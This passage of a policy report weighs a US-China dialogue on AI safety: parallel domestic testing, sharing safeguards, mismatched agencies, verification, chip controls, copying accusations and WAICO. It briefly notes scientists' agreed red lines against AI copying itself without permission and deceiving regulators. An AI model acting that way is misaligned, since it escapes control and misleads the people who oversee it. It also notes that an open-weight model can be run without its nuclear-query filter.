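The country being contacted may also not respond. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok do not yet see how an AI channel would do better. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom they interviewed, thinks the channel could easily be set up but doubts that the two sides will use it effectively. He also notes that the companies have no part in it.

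### Proposals that need no treaty

Sheehan calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel". He doubts that binding agreements are possible now, so he wants each country to reduce the risks of its own AI for its own reasons, whatever the other does. The two would warn each other about new dangers and share methods of testing for them. Government officials would handle the sensitive subjects, and scholars and scientists could cover the rest in unofficial talks.

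His plan does not depend on trust. An American official should not believe a Chinese one who merely promises to take a risk "very seriously". But a Chinese official who can explain how the testers measure the risk, and what they have found difficult, has shown that someone in the system has worked on it. Such an explanation is not evidence of good intentions, but it is evidence of understanding, and it could correct the kind of mistaken belief that makes a race more dangerous. If the conversation instead revealed that the other side had done no work on the risk, it would make the race more tense.

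The hardest question is what to share, since a method for testing whether a model can discover a new pathogen may also help someone build a model that can. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt one that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. These figures are illustrative, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Where direct technical exchange is too risky, he suggests discussing the general approach to testing.

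The think tank RAND has compared this kind of sharing with the Cold War, when American officials gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. A lock made a Soviet weapon less likely to go off without authorisation, which also protected Americans, and did not make the weapon more powerful. Siddiqui and colleagues cite Cold War cooperation to prevent accidental detonation as proof that rivals can work together on a technology they are competing over.

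AI safeguards are harder to separate from the technology they protect than the locks on nuclear weapons are. One of the closer equivalents to such a lock is a filter for questions about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic developed with the American agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. Other developers are already learning the method through an industry group, according to Asia Society. Sharing it with Chinese companies would probably reveal little about how to build a stronger model. However, the filter does not stay on an open-weight model the way a lock stays on a weapon, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

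Asia Society expects the dialogue to take one to two years to produce a mixture of technical exchanges, political oversight and small confidence-building measures. It suggests starting with biological, chemical and nuclear risks, because neither country wants these abilities to spread. Hacking is a more difficult subject, because each government suspects the other of hacking it. Hacking is also the only ability that counts under the American government's new classified tests, so Washington is building the most expertise on one of the hardest subjects to discuss.

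Siddiqui and colleagues propose dividing the work further. Governments would discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep stolen model weights away from criminals and terrorists. Standards bodies would deal with ordinary product reliability, and companies would work on common labels for AI-generated content. Unofficial talks could go further than talks between governments. Chinese and Western scientists have already agreed in such meetings on "red lines" that include AI copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators.

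### What gets in the way

#### Mismatched agencies

In both countries, the people who understand frontier models mostly lack the power to make decisions about them, and those who have it lack the expertise. Asia Society calls this the expertise-authority gap. The Commerce Department's testing center knows more about evaluating models than any other American civilian agency but cannot stop a release. Its nominal Chinese counterpart, the CnAISDA network, leaves testing to its members. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make cooperating with it awkward.

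The officials leading the talks also face limits. Bessent has Trump's confidence, but his staff is small and his department does not usually handle AI. China's foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate but cannot give orders to the army, the security services or the internet regulator.

This obstacle comes mainly from how each government is organised, and it would exist even between friendly countries. Different safety priorities play a smaller part. China's strongest AI regulator grew out of information control, so much of its expertise is in content, while American evaluators have concentrated on dangerous AI capabilities.

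#### Verification

Nobody outside a military can easily check whether a person approved a particular strike, or whether that person considered the decision before approving it. Commercial models are also hard for outsiders to check, because a developer can keep its strongest model private.

Even if both countries wanted the same level of safety, rivalry and unequal access to models would still make it harder to cooperate on safety testing. Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model, according to Asia Society, and people in Washington can easily interpret that as a request for American technology. Access is unequal because most leading Chinese models have open weights. American testers can download these models and examine them in full, while Chinese testers can only send prompts to the best American models, if they can use them at all.

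#### Chip controls

Chinese officials want American chip controls lifted, and the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, where governments routinely exchange concessions. Sheehan insists that Washington should not loosen the controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, because a country that tests its models only as a favour to another will do it badly. He would end the dialogue if China wanted only such a bargain.

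The United States imposed the controls because of its rivalry with China, not because of how Chinese companies test their models. The controls still affect safety, since Chinese developers say they have too little computing power for thorough testing.

#### Accusations of copying

On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of running "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the answers of American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless".

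The dispute over Chinese developers collecting American models' answers is also mostly rivalry, because the main complaint is that Chinese companies are taking a shortcut to American abilities. There is a real safety concern too, since a company could copy a model's skills without its safeguards. But the dispute makes it harder for the two countries to address that concern together, because American companies trying to stop the collection will hesitate to let Chinese evaluators send their models thousands of test questions.

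#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China prefers to discuss AI rules in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi promoted at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025 and which opened in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Society expects Beijing to steer AI governance towards the United Nations and bodies that China leads, which will affect what it wants from bilateral talks with Washington.

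Different priorities explain part of this. Zhou Bo, who works at the same Tsinghua center as Sun, told China Daily that China's international work on AI mostly serves the needs of developing countries, through open-source models, infrastructure and training, though developed countries are welcome to take part. Developing countries may reasonably care more about getting useful AI than about an accident at an AI laboratory in California.

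The two countries also compete over who writes the rules. Leadership in international AI diplomacy is one of the three aims of Trump's AI Action Plan, so his administration has little reason to strengthen WAICO, which is based in Shanghai. WAICO and bilateral talks can coexist, however, because a hotline between the two countries with the most capable models would be useful whatever WAICO decides about training or infrastructure.

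### Whether talks help China or delay American action

Critics of engagement can make a reasonable case. Chinese developers are behind, so they have more to learn from exchanging testing methods. Beijing can use the prospect of a friendly summit to discourage new chip controls, and because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, American officials may postpone a restriction to protect a tariff deal. If the talks lead only to further talks, politicians could also claim to be dealing with the danger while companies carry on as before.

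Events in 2026 give only limited support to the second fear. The three agencies made their copying accusations 15 days before Xi's state visit began. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. But the controls might have been stricter without the talks. China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, for example, although Bessent told CNBC that few orders had come in.

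The other objections also have good answers. American officials can choose what to share, and Sheehan thinks the United States could also learn from how China registers and tests models. American safety depends partly on Chinese safety, because a better-tested Chinese model is less likely to cause an accident that spreads across borders, even if the improvement helps a Chinese company.

Some Chinese observers are suspicious of the United States. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem, because the United States openly wants to widen its lead. Beijing has objected to safety measures that could stop China from catching up.

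If Washington refused to regulate its own developers until China had signed an agreement, the delay would be a serious problem. Sheehan's approach avoids this because he expects the most important decisions to be domestic and wants neither country to wait for the other. Talks could even speed up American rules. Opponents of those rules often argue that China is racing ahead without precautions, and regular meetings between testers would give Congress better evidence of whether this is true.
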